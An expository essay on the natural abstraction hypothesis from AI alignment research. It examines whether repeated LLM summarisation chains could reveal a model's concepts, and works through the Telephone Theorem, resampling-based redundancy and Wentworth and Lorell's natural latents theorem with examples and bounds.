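# Natural abstraction and repeated summarisation: do stable summaries show which concepts a model uses?

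## The hypothesis and the proposed test

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that good small summaries of the world exist, and that a wide range of minds, human and artificial, learn the same ones. It comes from research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, and John Wentworth has done most of the work of developing it. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time people work on it.

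One proposed test of the hypothesis needs only access to a language model. The model summarises a text, then summarises the summary, and so on. If the summaries become stable, they might reflect the concepts the model uses. This conclusion depends on several separate inferences, each of which can fail on its own.

### The claim and its parts

An abstraction is a description that discards most detail about a system and keeps what is needed for some range of predictions. A gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but someone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only the angle through which the gear has turned. Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) explains that noise between the gear and distant parts of the machine wipes out information about the motion of individual atoms, but not about the gear's rotation. Similarly, when balls bounce in a sealed box,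 the slightest uncertainty about their positions grows until an observer can make predictions about them only from conserved quantities, such as their total energy and number.

Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can hold all the information about it that is relevant far away. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

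Wentworth proposed a different kind of experiment for each sub-claim. To test abstractability, an experimenter would run a detailed simulation of a realistic system and measure how few numbers carry the information that reaches distant parts. To test human-compatibility, they would check whether a person recognises what those numbers describe. To test convergence, they would train a system in a simulated world whose abstractions they already know, then look for those abstractions inside the trained system. None of these tests was easy in 2021 because the brute-force calculation was infeasible, so Wentworth's plan began with finding algorithms that could make the calculation practical.

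Abstractability is the least contentious part. *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a set of slides by Wentworth, argues that something like it must often be true for science to work as it does. Billions of things could conceivably affect a sled's speed down a slope, but an early physicist gets consistent speeds by controlling perhaps a dozen of them. Convergence is harder to establish. The main argument is that different minds have to predict similar things, because few things have effects that can be predicted from a distance. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction, as would almost any other creature in its place, but none would gain from tracking each hair.

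The mouse example comes from *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long review of Wentworth's agenda that divides the hypothesis differently. Its universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. Its redundant information hypothesis is that the right mathematical description of natural abstractions is as functions of information that an observer could read off from many separate parts of a system. For example, an observer could work out how fast a whole gear is turning from any small patch of it, but couldn't work out the velocity of one particular atom from a distant patch.

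Either of these two claims could be true without the other. Minds might share concepts for reasons unrelated to redundancy, and redundant information might be well defined without being what minds pick out. Redundancy is also too permissive to define a concept by itself. A gear's temperature is as redundant as its speed, so any weighted sum of the two is redundant too, but nobody thinks in such sums. The review therefore lists a further claim under universality, that the abstractions minds use form a roughly discrete set with gaps between them. The gaps matter for reading a machine's concepts because, without them, a human word could be close to a machine's concept without matching it.

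### Why anyone wants the hypothesis to be true

A world model is the part of a system that represents how its environment is and how it will change. People's values concern things like trees, friends and music, which nobody has defined in terms of particles. An engineer who wants an AI to protect trees therefore needs some way to locate the AI's representation of a tree. *Convergence of abstractions*, a research group's page on the subject, describes the hope that if a system's world model represents human values accurately enough, a relatively simple optimiser could take that representation as its target. The same page calls this far from a sufficient plan for safe superintelligence.

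Thane Ruthenis has built two research agendas on the idea. Ruthenis's *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* assumes we have tools that can read and edit an AI's world model, but not its plans or goals. Ruthenis argues that these tools would be enough for robust alignment, because engineers could either find the concept they want and retrain the AI to aim at it, or discard everything except the world model and train a new decision-maker on top.

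The natural abstraction hypothesis is the reason to expect familiar concepts in a world model. Ruthenis adds an engineering argument that the world model's contents need a consistent format because many parts of a mind have to consult it. Someone who worked out that format could read the whole world model at once. Ruthenis concedes that the evidence from trained models was less encouraging. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It then answered questions about the tower accordingly, but did not mention the tower when asked about Rome. If the model had kept all its facts about Rome in one place, the edit should have changed those answers too. Ruthenis suspects that either the tools of the time could not detect unified world models or such models appear only in more capable systems.

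Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes building a separate world model that people can read from the start, instead of trying to read a trained AI. A program would compress a large and varied body of data by searching for its shortest exact description, with length measured in a language that people already understand, such as Python. Storing a shared fact once, at a higher level, takes less space than repeating it in every low-level part, so the shortest description should be a hierarchy of abstractions. Writing it as an opaque neural network would make it longer, because every parameter adds to the length.

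The program must solve three problems. It must learn an abstraction from samples of the low-level parts that make it up, recognise that abstraction when it is attached to different parts, and divide raw data into samples that make this possible. Ruthenis considers the theory of learning abstractions well developed and the theory of dividing data barely begun. Ruthenis also acknowledges a circularity, since learning abstractions requires recognising them, which requires having already learnt some.

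Both agendas need learners to agree on concepts like justice as well as on trees and dogs. A tree is a compact object with plenty of examples, so learners have little reason to define it differently. "Justice" depends on human instincts and history, and two societies can disagree about it without either being wrong about the physical world. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) argues that nearly every learner should find the concept of an apple, because treating an apple as one object replaces something like 10^25 degrees of freedom with a handful. The post leaves open whether a language model's notion of "good" is equally secure.

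Even for apples, agreement on ordinary cases can be misleading evidence that a model and a person share a concept. Image classifiers label photographs of apples much as people do, but a barely visible change to the pixels can make a classifier label an apple a toaster with full confidence. A concept may also be natural but too large for a person to grasp, and *Natural Abstractions* attaches the same caveat to its universality claims. These problems make the hypothesis less useful for alignment researchers, because it is doubtful that the concepts they most want to find, such as human values, are shared. The hypothesis itself could still be true, since it doesn't claim that every concept is shared.

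### A summary chain, step by step

A summary chain is a sequence of texts, each a summary of the previous one and written without access to any before that. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form, in which each step receives only a fixed prompt template and the previous output. Anything a step omits is lost unless the model later guesses it. This makes the procedure look relevant to natural abstractions, since Wentworth's Telephone Theorem concerns such chains and shows that they eventually stop losing information.

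Suppose the source text is this invented news item of 56 words:

*On Tuesday night the river Orl rose two metres and flooded the lower half of Brask. The mayor, Ida Venn, had closed the old bridge at noon, so nobody was on it when it fell. Forty families slept in the school gym. The bakery gave them bread. Engineers say a new bridge will take three years.*

The experimenter asks for a summary within a word limit, opens a fresh session, pastes in only the summary, and asks for a summary of that. The limit can shrink at every step or stay the same. The outputs below are also invented and only illustrate how the two versions differ.

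| Step | Shrinking limit | Constant limit of 30 words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 words: The river Orl flooded Brask on Tuesday night and destroyed the old bridge, which the mayor had closed in time. Forty families left their homes. Rebuilding will take three years. | The same text |
| 2 | 15 words: A flood in Brask destroyed the old bridge, which the mayor had already closed. | Tuesday's flood in Brask destroyed the old bridge, which the mayor had closed in time. Forty families left their homes. Rebuilding will take three years. |
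| 3 | 8 words: A flood destroyed a closed bridge in Brask. | No change |
| 4 | 4 words: Flood destroys a bridge. | No change |

Let $T_0$ be the source text and $S$ the summariser with its instruction. The constant version repeats one operation, $T_{n+1} = S(T_n)$, and can reach a fixed point, a text for which $S(T) = T$. Here it does so at step 2. The shrinking version applies a different instruction each time, so no text can stay unchanged for long. An eight-word sentence, for example, has to change when the limit is four words. This version gives the order in which details are lost, with the families dropped before the mayor and the mayor before the flood.

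The two versions have different weaknesses. In the shrinking chain, the experimenter forces every cut, and the final "flood" and "bridge" partly depend on where the experimenter chose to stop. In the constant chain, the mention of the forty families survives, but the text is five words under the limit, so the summariser did not have to cut anything else to make room for it. The loss of the river's name at step 2 is more informative, because the summariser dropped it even though the text already fitted the limit.

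In the example, several sentences of the source point to the flood, and only one mentions the bread. If chains tend to keep what many sentences support, that would fit the redundant information hypothesis. But the journalist decided how often to mention the water, so redundancy in a text is partly the author's choice, unlike the redundancy in a gear.

### Three results that share the name "convergence"

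People who run chains like these often report that the texts "converge", and the word covers results with quite different implications.

The weakest form of stability is settling, where one chain stops changing. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise fifty abstracts of machine-learning papers, ten times each. With the randomness of the output set to zero, every abstract reached a version that the model returned unchanged, after 2.6 revisions on average. Some of this stability came from the prompt, which told the model to keep any sentence that was already optimal. A chain can also settle into a cycle. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that texts put through 15 rounds of paraphrasing ended up rotating among a limited set of versions.

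Merging is a stronger result, in which chains from different source texts arrive at the same text or the same region of similar texts. That text or region is then an attractor. Wu and colleagues' phrase "model-preferred" region suggests merging, but they measure distance only between each abstract and later versions of itself. The prompt forbade any change of meaning, and the first revision altered about 6 per cent of an abstract on average, with later revisions altering less. The fifty abstracts stayed the same in substance. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) cites evidence nearer to merging, from an earlier study of telephone-game chains in which toxicity, positivity and difficulty drifted towards equilibrium values. But these are properties of tone and style, which texts about different things can share.

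Merging may even count against the natural abstraction hypothesis. If repeated summarisation reduces a story about a flood and a story about an election to the same bland sentence, that sentence reflects the summariser and contains no information about either event.

The hypothesis predicts that different models, starting from the same source, will keep the same content. *Attention Flows* (2026) comes close to measuring this for a single summarisation step. Nine models summarised 150 novels under four prompts, producing 5,400 summaries, which overlapped only marginally with the novels' Wikipedia summaries. This is discouraging early evidence on whether models keep what people keep. Because the study used only one step, it cannot show whether longer chains would bring model and human summaries closer.

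A separate literature uses "convergence" to mean that models' internal representations become more similar. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes studies in which more powerful models had more similar representations than weaker ones. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* reports that a team at the university re-examined what the similarity scores meant and found a more complex picture. Two models could have similar representations and still write different summaries, so evidence of one kind of convergence can't replace evidence of the other.

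### What the test has to assume

The test is relevant to readable AI only if three inferences hold. We must be able to infer from a stable summary that the model uses a concept, from the model's use of that concept that other minds share it, and from this sharing that people can read the model's world model.

A summary can stay stable for reasons that have little to do with the model's concepts. The word limit may leave room to spare, or the instruction may ask for preservation. The model may also have learnt what summaries look like. News reports lead with the flood, so a model trained on them will too. To get past these explanations, an experimenter would have to show that the model also uses the surviving concept elsewhere, for instance in its predictions or internal states. A concept's absence from a summary doesn't show that the model lacks it, either. The mayor drops out of the shrinking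 chain above, and no one would conclude that the model has no concept of a mayor. At best, a chain ranks what matters in one text for one task, and it doesn't list the concepts a model has.

If the model does use the concept, other minds may share it because the world is built that way, or because they all learnt from the same writing. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously. It compared language models with activity in the human brain's language network and found no sign that training on more abstract code produced a better match. It attributes the match to training on natural language. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues more generally that similar learners under similar pressures can arrive at the same concepts without those concepts being features of the world.

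A summary chain is poorly suited to distinguishing these explanations, because a person wrote the source text using human concepts such as "bridge" and "flood", and the model must answer in human words. Wentworth's simulations would start below the level of human concepts and test whether those concepts emerge.

The last inference, to a readable world model, needs evidence that a summary cannot provide, because a summary is only an output. An engineer cannot tell from the word "flood" in a summary where the model stores what it knows about floods, or whether an edit made there would affect everything the model believes about rivers and insurance. The Eiffel Tower experiment failed at this step, although nobody had doubted that the model could write sensibly about the tower.

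No published study appears to run the whole test. Searches of preprints and the wider web up to October 2026 found none that runs summary chains until the summaries are stable, checks the result against the model's own concepts and then compares it with other minds. *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction* (2024) does something similar, putting people and models through chains of reproduction to compare how they abstract. The other experiments on chains give indirect evidence, each about one of the inferences above.

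## What information survives a long chain

The Telephone Theorem describes what information is left at the end of a long chain in which each step receives only what the previous step passed on. It is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line, each hearing only the player before. The original words are usually lost by the end, but the last player can often guess roughly how long the message was, because players pass on length fairly reliably.

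Wentworth meant the game as a model of the physical world. Suppose someone tries to measure a toaster's temperature from the air across the kitchen. The toaster can affect the distant air only through the layers of air in between, so each layer corresponds to one whisperer. Statisticians use the term Markov blanket for a set of variables that separates two parts of a system in this way. A series of nested blankets forms a Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends only on the previous one.

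### The theorem and its proof

Let $M_1 \to M_2 \to M_3 \to \dots$ be the chain of messages, and let $I_n$ be the mutual information between $M_1$ and $M_n$, which is the number of bits a listener learns about the original message from the $n$th.

This number can never rise. Imagine a listener who hears both $M_n$ and $M_{n+1}$. The player who produced $M_{n+1}$ had nothing but $M_n$ to go on, so hearing the later message as well adds nothing, and the pair is worth exactly $I_n$ bits. But the pair is also worth $I_{n+1}$ bits plus whatever $M_n$ adds for someone who already knows $M_{n+1}$. Setting the two totals equal gives the loss at each step:

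$$I_n - I_{n+1} = I(M_1; M_n \mid M_{n+1}) \geq 0$$

The number also cannot fall below zero, so if it starts out finite, it must approach a limit, and the losses must shrink towards zero.

The rest of the proof concerns what a listener believes. After hearing $M_n$, a listener who knows exactly how the chain works can assign a probability to every possible original message. Call this forecast $P(M_1 \mid M_n)$. The information lost between position $n$ and any later position $m$ equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

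$$I_n - I_m = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{KL}\big( P(M_1 \mid M_n) \,\|\, P(M_1 \mid M_m) \big) \right]$$

Far enough along, the chain loses almost no more information, so the left side is close to zero and all later forecasts nearly agree. *Natural Abstractions* gives the formal version, in which the forecasts converge in probability.

A listener who forgets the words of $M_n$ and remembers only the conditional distribution $P(M_1 \mid M_n)$ can predict the original, $M_1$, just as well as before. This distribution therefore contains all the information about the original that survives a long chain.

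Suppose the message names a colour, red or blue, and a shape, circle or square, with every combination equally likely, so it carries two bits of information. Every player repeats the colour perfectly but swaps the shape one time in ten. About 1.53 bits about the original message remain after one step and 1.01 after ten, and the amount approaches exactly one bit as the chain grows. In that limit, the last message still reveals the original colour but gives no information about the shape.

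Wentworth concludes in the progress report in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that information is "either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run", and that only deterministic constraints can conserve it. A deterministic constraint is a quantity that has exactly the same value in one layer as in the next, like the colour here. Wentworth welcomed this because it offers an alternative to the brute-force calculation that held up the planned experiments, which involves high-dimensional integrals. Looking for conserved quantities means solving equations, which is also hard but much more tractable.

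### Survival without perfect copying

Information can survive a chain even when nobody copies anything perfectly, so the slogan about perfect conservation needs qualifying. In Wentworth's own example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an original, then throws the original away. Each cut has an independent random error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. They then repeat the process with each new piece, so the number of strings doubles at every step.

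No string matches its parent. The average length of all the strings in a layer is much steadier, because their errors partly cancel. Step $k$ introduces $2^k$ new errors, which add only $\sigma^2/2^k$ to the variance of the average. After $n$ steps the average differs from the original length by noise with variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{2^n}\right) = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2^n}\right)\sigma^2$$

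and this tends to $\sigma^2$. If someone cuts only one new piece at each step, nothing cancels and the variance grows to $n\sigma^2$.

To turn these variances into bits, we need to know how much the original lengths vary. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $3\sigma$. When the noise variance is $v$, the surviving information is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + 9\sigma^2/v)$ bits.

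| Steps | Bits left, two copies of every string | Bits left, one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 | 1.66 |
| 2 | 1.85 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.66 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 1.66 | 0.06 |
| Limit | 1.66 | 0 |

An endless chain of doubling thus keeps as much information as a single copy. The averages of neighbouring layers never agree exactly, but the gap shrinks at every step, so the deterministic constraint holds only in the limit. Short accounts of the theorem tend to omit this, which can lead readers to think that information survives only through exact copying. Wentworth suspected that every constraint that holds only in the limit works by averaging out independent errors, but had no proof.

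### Redundant information as what survives resampling

The length of the string survives because many strings carry it at once. Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses this observation to define redundant information without a chain. The procedure starts with a large set of variables, each with a known value. Each step discards one variable's value and draws a new one from its probability distribution given all the others. The redundant information is whatever can still be learned about the starting values from the final values after many steps.

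The simplest case has two variables, a coin flip and a written record of it. We alternately discard each variable and resample it from the other. If the record is always accurate, the original result survives indefinitely. But if the record is wrong one time in ten, each resampling has a one-in-ten chance of switching the value, and after a hundred of them almost no information about the original flip remains.

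A gear holds a vast number of records of its rotation, one in each patch of metal. If someone discards the atomic motions in one patch and draws new ones consistent with the other patches, the new motions will fit the same rotation.

Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling and use it to draw samples from complicated distributions. They want the influence of the starting point to fade quickly, so that the samples are representative. Wentworth is interested in the information about the starting point that persists for many steps.

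If a system has finitely many variables and every combination of values has nonzero probability, Gibbs sampling eventually loses all information about its starting state, so the redundant information is strictly zero. Wentworth therefore assumes infinitely many variables, which raises the question of whether to take the number of variables or the number of steps to infinity first.

The answer matters, as another of Wentworth's examples shows. Suppose $N$ people have measured the same stick, each with error $\sigma$, and we repeatedly resample the stick's length from the measurements, then all the measurements from the length. Each round moves the length by about $\sigma\sqrt{2/N}$ in a random direction, so after $T$ rounds it has drifted by about $\sigma\sqrt{2T/N}$. After a hundred rounds, the drift is $1.4\sigma$ with a hundred measurements, which is more than the typical error of a single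 measurement, and $0.014\sigma$ with a million. Given enough rounds, the length drifts far from its starting value in both cases. Wentworth left the order of the limits in $N$ and $T$ for a mathematician to work out.

In the proposed link between resampling and the Telephone Theorem, information that gets through a great many layers must be readable from each layer separately. Resampling a variable in one layer then can't destroy that information, because the other layers still determine it. Resampling should therefore conserve everything that any chain of nested layers conserves, whichever direction the chain runs in. This would improve on the original theorem, where the surviving summary can depend on which direction counts as "far away".

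Nobody had turned this argument into a proof when *Natural Abstractions* reviewed it in 2023. The review offers its own sketch but doesn't guarantee that a proof is possible. Wentworth also wanted to show that distant parts of a system become independent once the redundant information is known. The original argument for that relied on another theorem, that variables still interact only with their neighbours after the redundant information is fixed. Wentworth told the reviewers that the proof sketch for this theorem was incorrect and that the theorem might be false.

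Leon Lang, who co-wrote the review, raised a more philosophical objection in a comment on *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. The universe doesn't resample anything, so somebody has to supply the probabilities from which the new values are drawn. If those probabilities depend on the observer, the resulting abstractions seem to depend on the observer too. Wentworth had responded to a similar worry earlier, in the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, by comparing information at a distance to the conservation of energy. Writing the law down takes an observer, but energy was conserved before there were any observers. The comparison is only partly convincing, because energy is conserved in each individual history of a system, whereas mutual information is defined only relative to a probability distribution over possible histories.

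### What the theorem leaves open

The natural abstraction hypothesis requires the surviving summary to be small, but the Telephone Theorem doesn't limit its size. If every player repeats the message perfectly, all the information survives and the forecast is always certain, so the theorem holds even though nobody has abstracted anything. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth had described the claim that far-away information fits into a summary much smaller than the system as "basically proven", while admitting that the size of the summary still needed work. *Natural Abstractions* objects that the size is the whole claim. Wentworth later accepted this, explaining that experience with physics had made having only a few deterministic constraints seem natural. Evidence for small summaries has to come from measuring actual systems.

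A count of bits also does not show how a system stores them. Suppose a player passes each message through a one-way permutation, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled message contains every bit of the original, but listeners can't practically recover the original from it. Two minds could likewise hold the same information in forms that neither could translate. Wentworth agreed that the early theory lacked an account of representation. An agent's latent variables are those it uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's latent variables must be a function of another's.

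The most damaging objection is that the theorem describes an infinitely long chain, but a gear's rotation matters only to things fairly near the gear. Someone a few feet away can use the rotation to make predictions. In another galaxy, noise has erased that information along with information about the motions of the atoms, and by the heat death of the universe nothing about the gear will matter anywhere. The infinite limit therefore discards the abstraction that the theory was supposed to explain. The resampling version has the same problem, because the world contains finitely many gears and trees.

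Wentworth agreed that the theory had to cover finite cases and later said that this had been harder than expected. *The Lightcone Theorem*, Wentworth's proposed replacement for the Telephone Theorem as a foundation, is one attempt to cover them. In each step of resampling, a variable can influence only its neighbours. After $T$ steps, two variables more than $2T$ links apart can't have been affected by any of the same new randomness, so they are independent given the starting state. This holds for a finite number of steps, but the starting state is as large as the whole system, and it remains a hope that a much smaller summary of it would do the same job.

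Another attempt, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which Wentworth published with David Lorell in 2025, deals with approximate redundancy. It considers a variable that one part of a system determines almost as well as the whole system does. Redrawing the variable from that part alone should change very little, and the post bounds the error. About two months later, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proposed a version that uses a different measure of error.

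The critics suggest looking for plateaus, stretches of a chain over which almost no further information about the source is lost. The example of the coloured shapes shows why this might work. If the players still swap the shape one time in ten, but also get the colour wrong one time in a million, both are lost in the limit, and by the theorem zero bits survive. But by step 20 the shape has gone and the colour is almost untouched, and over the next 980 steps the chain loses only about 0.01 bits. Someone who plotted the information against the number of steps would see a long flat stretch at one bit and learn that the message contained one durable fact. A gear's rotation would have a similar plateau, somewhere between the scale of its atoms and the distance at which noise obscures it.

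One version of the idea comes with a guarantee. Suppose $n$ variables jointly carry information about some target, and we remove them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information. The total loss can't exceed the target's entropy, $H$ bits, so at some step even the largest possible loss is at most $H/n$. With 1,000 variables and a 10-bit target, that is a hundredth of a bit. No single remaining variable then adds more than this to what the others carry, so the information left is redundant.

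The guarantee is limited because a single step that loses little information doesn't establish a plateau. In the string chain with one copy per step, the hundredth cut loses only about 0.0006 bits, even though the chain eventually loses everything. A flat stretch would need to be long, with a steep drop on either side, to identify an abstraction. Nobody has shown that real systems have such clearly separated levels. The loss might be gradual at every scale, and the shape of the curve also depends on how one divides the system into variables.

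### Early calculations

Before he had the Telephone Theorem, Wentworth measured the size of these summaries in an artificial network of 50,000 variables scattered over a plane, with links only between neighbours. Each variable was a randomly weighted sum of those feeding into it, plus normally distributed noise. In such a linear-Gaussian network, one can use ordinary matrix arithmetic to calculate how many numbers are needed to summarise all the information one region carries about another.

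For distant regions of about 110 variables each, the summary contained about 3 to 10 numbers, depending on which very small values one treats as rounding error. Wentworth then kept one region and swapped the other for a different distant region. Two of the three main summary numbers stayed nearly the same, with correlations of about 0.996. When he enlarged a region, its boundary gained variables but the summary didn't grow, which rules out the explanation that the summary is just a list of the boundary variables.

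These results fit abstractability well, but the test conditions favoured it. In networks without a spatial layout, where any two variables are only a few links apart, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 numbers and often failed to match between regions. The strength of the links also mattered, because weak links let noise erase everything and strong links made a single pattern dominate the whole network. Wentworth set the strength at the border between these two uninteresting cases, reasoning that a system that abstracts well there should do so anywhere. The calculation also couldn't test whether the summaries match human concepts, because people have no concepts for patches of a random network.

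Wentworth had hoped to extend the method to more realistic systems by treating them as approximately linear in small regions, but chaos made this unworkable. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* explains that a chaotic system keeps returning close to earlier states by long routes, so nobody can tell from a small region which information chaos will destroy.

Two later attempts never got a proper write-up. Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to their neighbours, and by Wentworth's account it basically did not work. He also reported that a calculation of "local" abstractions in an image-generating network had worked quite well, but without a published method or result, this is weak evidence. The Game of Life attempt is more informative, because people readily see objects in the grid,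 such as the small moving patterns called gliders, and a method for finding natural abstractions ought to find them too.

The critics proposed an experiment on images of handwritten digits. A program would resample an image pixel by pixel for many rounds, predicting each pixel from all the others. If the theory is right, a six should remain a six, perhaps in a more idealised form. The critics warned that the prediction model might be too poor for the result to mean much.

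### From physical layers to summaries

A summary chain is a Markov chain, which is all the Telephone Theorem requires, so information about the source text can never increase along the chain and must eventually level off. A model may correctly guess a detail that an earlier step dropped. But it would have been just as likely to make that guess for any other source that led to the same intermediate summary, so the guess adds no information about the source.

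Since the theorem holds for every Markov chain, this levelling off is not evidence that the surviving content is a natural abstraction. In the kitchen, physics determines what information gets from the toaster to the thermometer, regardless of who is trying to predict it. But in a summary chain, one model produces every step, so that model's tendencies determine what survives. A summariser that always kept place names and dropped numbers would preserve place names indefinitely. Similarly, the whisperers in the game preserve the message's length, even though the message isn't about its length.

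The small size of the final summary is also less impressive in a text chain than in Wentworth's network, because the experimenter sets it in advance. Wentworth discovered that a few numbers were enough. Thirty words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 470 bits, however rich the source.

The length of the string survives because every step makes more copies of it, whereas summarising removes repetition. Five sentences about a flood may become one phrase, and if a later step drops that phrase, no other sentence is left to restore it. The phrase may still last for hundreds of steps because a language model can copy short phrases very accurately, but its survival then reflects accurate copying more than how much of the source supported it.

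Hiding one sentence at a time and having the model rewrite it from the rest would be a closer textual equivalent of resampling. In the story of the flood at Brask, the model would probably restore the flood each time, because several sentences imply it, while the bakery's bread would be lost the first time the sentence mentioning it was hidden. The new sentences would still come from the model's own expectations, so Lang's worry about the observer would still apply in full.

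## Can an abstraction be defined without reference to a model?

A test of the natural abstraction hypothesis needs a definition of "abstraction" that doesn't mention the summariser. If an experimenter defined an abstraction as whatever a summary chain keeps, a program that returns the first eight words of any text would pass. It would turn the story of the flood at Brask into "On Tuesday night the river Orl rose two" and then return that text unchanged at every later step. No stable result could count against the hypothesis. Before running the chain, the experimenter needs a way to work out which content should survive.

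The most developed answer is the theory of natural latents, which Wentworth and Lorell set out in 2025. Their definition doesn't refer to any particular mind's concepts, but it does need a probability distribution and a way of dividing the world into variables. Both are harder to supply for a text than for a gas or a gear.

### Mediation and redundancy

Two people, Alice and Bob, model the same environment and make the same predictions about it, but they may explain those predictions with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable could in principle work out the value of hers. Her variable need not be a function of his because, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out, theories with very different internal structures can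 make exactly the same predictions.

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the environment and $\Lambda$ a latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell impose two conditions on it:

- Mediation: $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$, so all the information they share goes through $\Lambda$.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

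A natural latent satisfies both. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one chunk don't help us predict the details of a distant one.

Each condition is easy to satisfy without the other. A complete copy of $X_1$ mediates, because conditioning on it fixes $X_1$ and leaves nothing to correlate with $X_2$. A constant is redundant, because its value is known without observing either variable. Requiring both conditions excludes latents that contain too little to mediate or too much to be redundant. A natural latent is therefore both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable.

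### When one person's concept must be a function of another's

The central theorem is that if Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's latent mediates, then Bob's latent determines Alice's. $X_1$ and $X_2$ each reveal the value of Alice's latent, so that value is information they share. All the information they share goes through Bob's latent, so Bob's latent must contain the value of Alice's.

The theorem also holds approximately. Write $\epsilon_{med}$ for the information that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share once we know Bob's latent, and $\epsilon_{red}$ for the most uncertainty that either part leaves about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell prove their bound with diagrams, but for two variables it also follows from two inequalities:

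$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \leq I(\Lambda_A; X_1 \mid \Lambda_B) + H(\Lambda_A \mid X_1)$$

$$I(\Lambda_A; X_1 \mid \Lambda_B) \leq I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda_B) + H(\Lambda_A \mid X_2)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits. Substituting one inequality into the other gives

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \leq \epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$$

When both errors are zero, Bob's latent leaves no uncertainty about Alice's.

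Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob may use any mediator, including a copy of $X_1$ or a copy of $X_2$. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in every case, it must be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If both people use natural latents, each one's latent is therefore a function of the other's.

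The guarantee rests on three assumptions. First, Alice and Bob must assign the same probability to every combination of values of $X_1$ and $X_2$, though they may disagree about everything else. The theorem therefore derives agreement about concepts from agreement about predictions. Second, they must divide the environment into the same $X_1$ and $X_2$. Third, Bob's latent must account for all, or very nearly all, of the dependence between the two parts.

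### A coin in two batches

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.6, each equally likely, and Alice sees two batches of flips. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, because the flips are independent once she knows it. To check redundancy, we ask how well she can work out the bias from one batch. The simplest method is a majority vote, guessing 0.6 if most flips are heads, 0.4 if most are tails, and at random if there is a tie.

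| Flips per batch | Majority vote is wrong | Uncertainty about the bias after one batch | Most uncertainty that Bob's latent can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.97 bits | 1 bit (no guarantee) |
| 10 | 27% | 0.75 bits | 1 bit (no guarantee) |
| 100 | 2% | 0.08 bits | 0.17 bits |

With ten flips per batch, the bound is 1.5 bits, which is more than the one bit the bias carries, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With a hundred flips per batch, any latent Bob uses to explain the dependence between the batches must contain at least 0.83 bits of information about the bias. The larger batches make the bias nearly a natural latent, although the coin is unchanged.

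Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder version where the bias can be any number between zero and one. No finite batch reveals such a bias exactly, so they ask about the majority result instead. With 1,000 flips per batch, knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half, for which the two majorities can easily differ.

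Their proven error bound gets worse as the number of variables grows, so they recommend grouping observations into a few large chunks. For instance, it is better to treat a thousand die rolls as two halves than as a thousand separate variables. This is sensible statistical advice, but it means that whether something is a natural latent depends partly on how someone groups the data.

### How often natural latents exist

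An exact natural latent exists only if the two parts have some quantity exactly in common and are independent given that quantity. (A constant counts if the parts are already independent.) Many related variables don't meet these conditions. For example, a pupil's marks in two exams may be correlated because both depend on ability, but neither mark reveals the ability exactly. Ability mediates between the marks but isn't redundant, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that another psychologist's explanation of the marks will include it.

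In 2023, Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised Wentworth's earlier mathematics on related grounds. One of his objections was that a key result about resampling required infinitely many variables, so it didn't apply to windows, which are finite in number. The 2025 theorem largely resolves this problem because it works for two variables and expresses its errors in bits.

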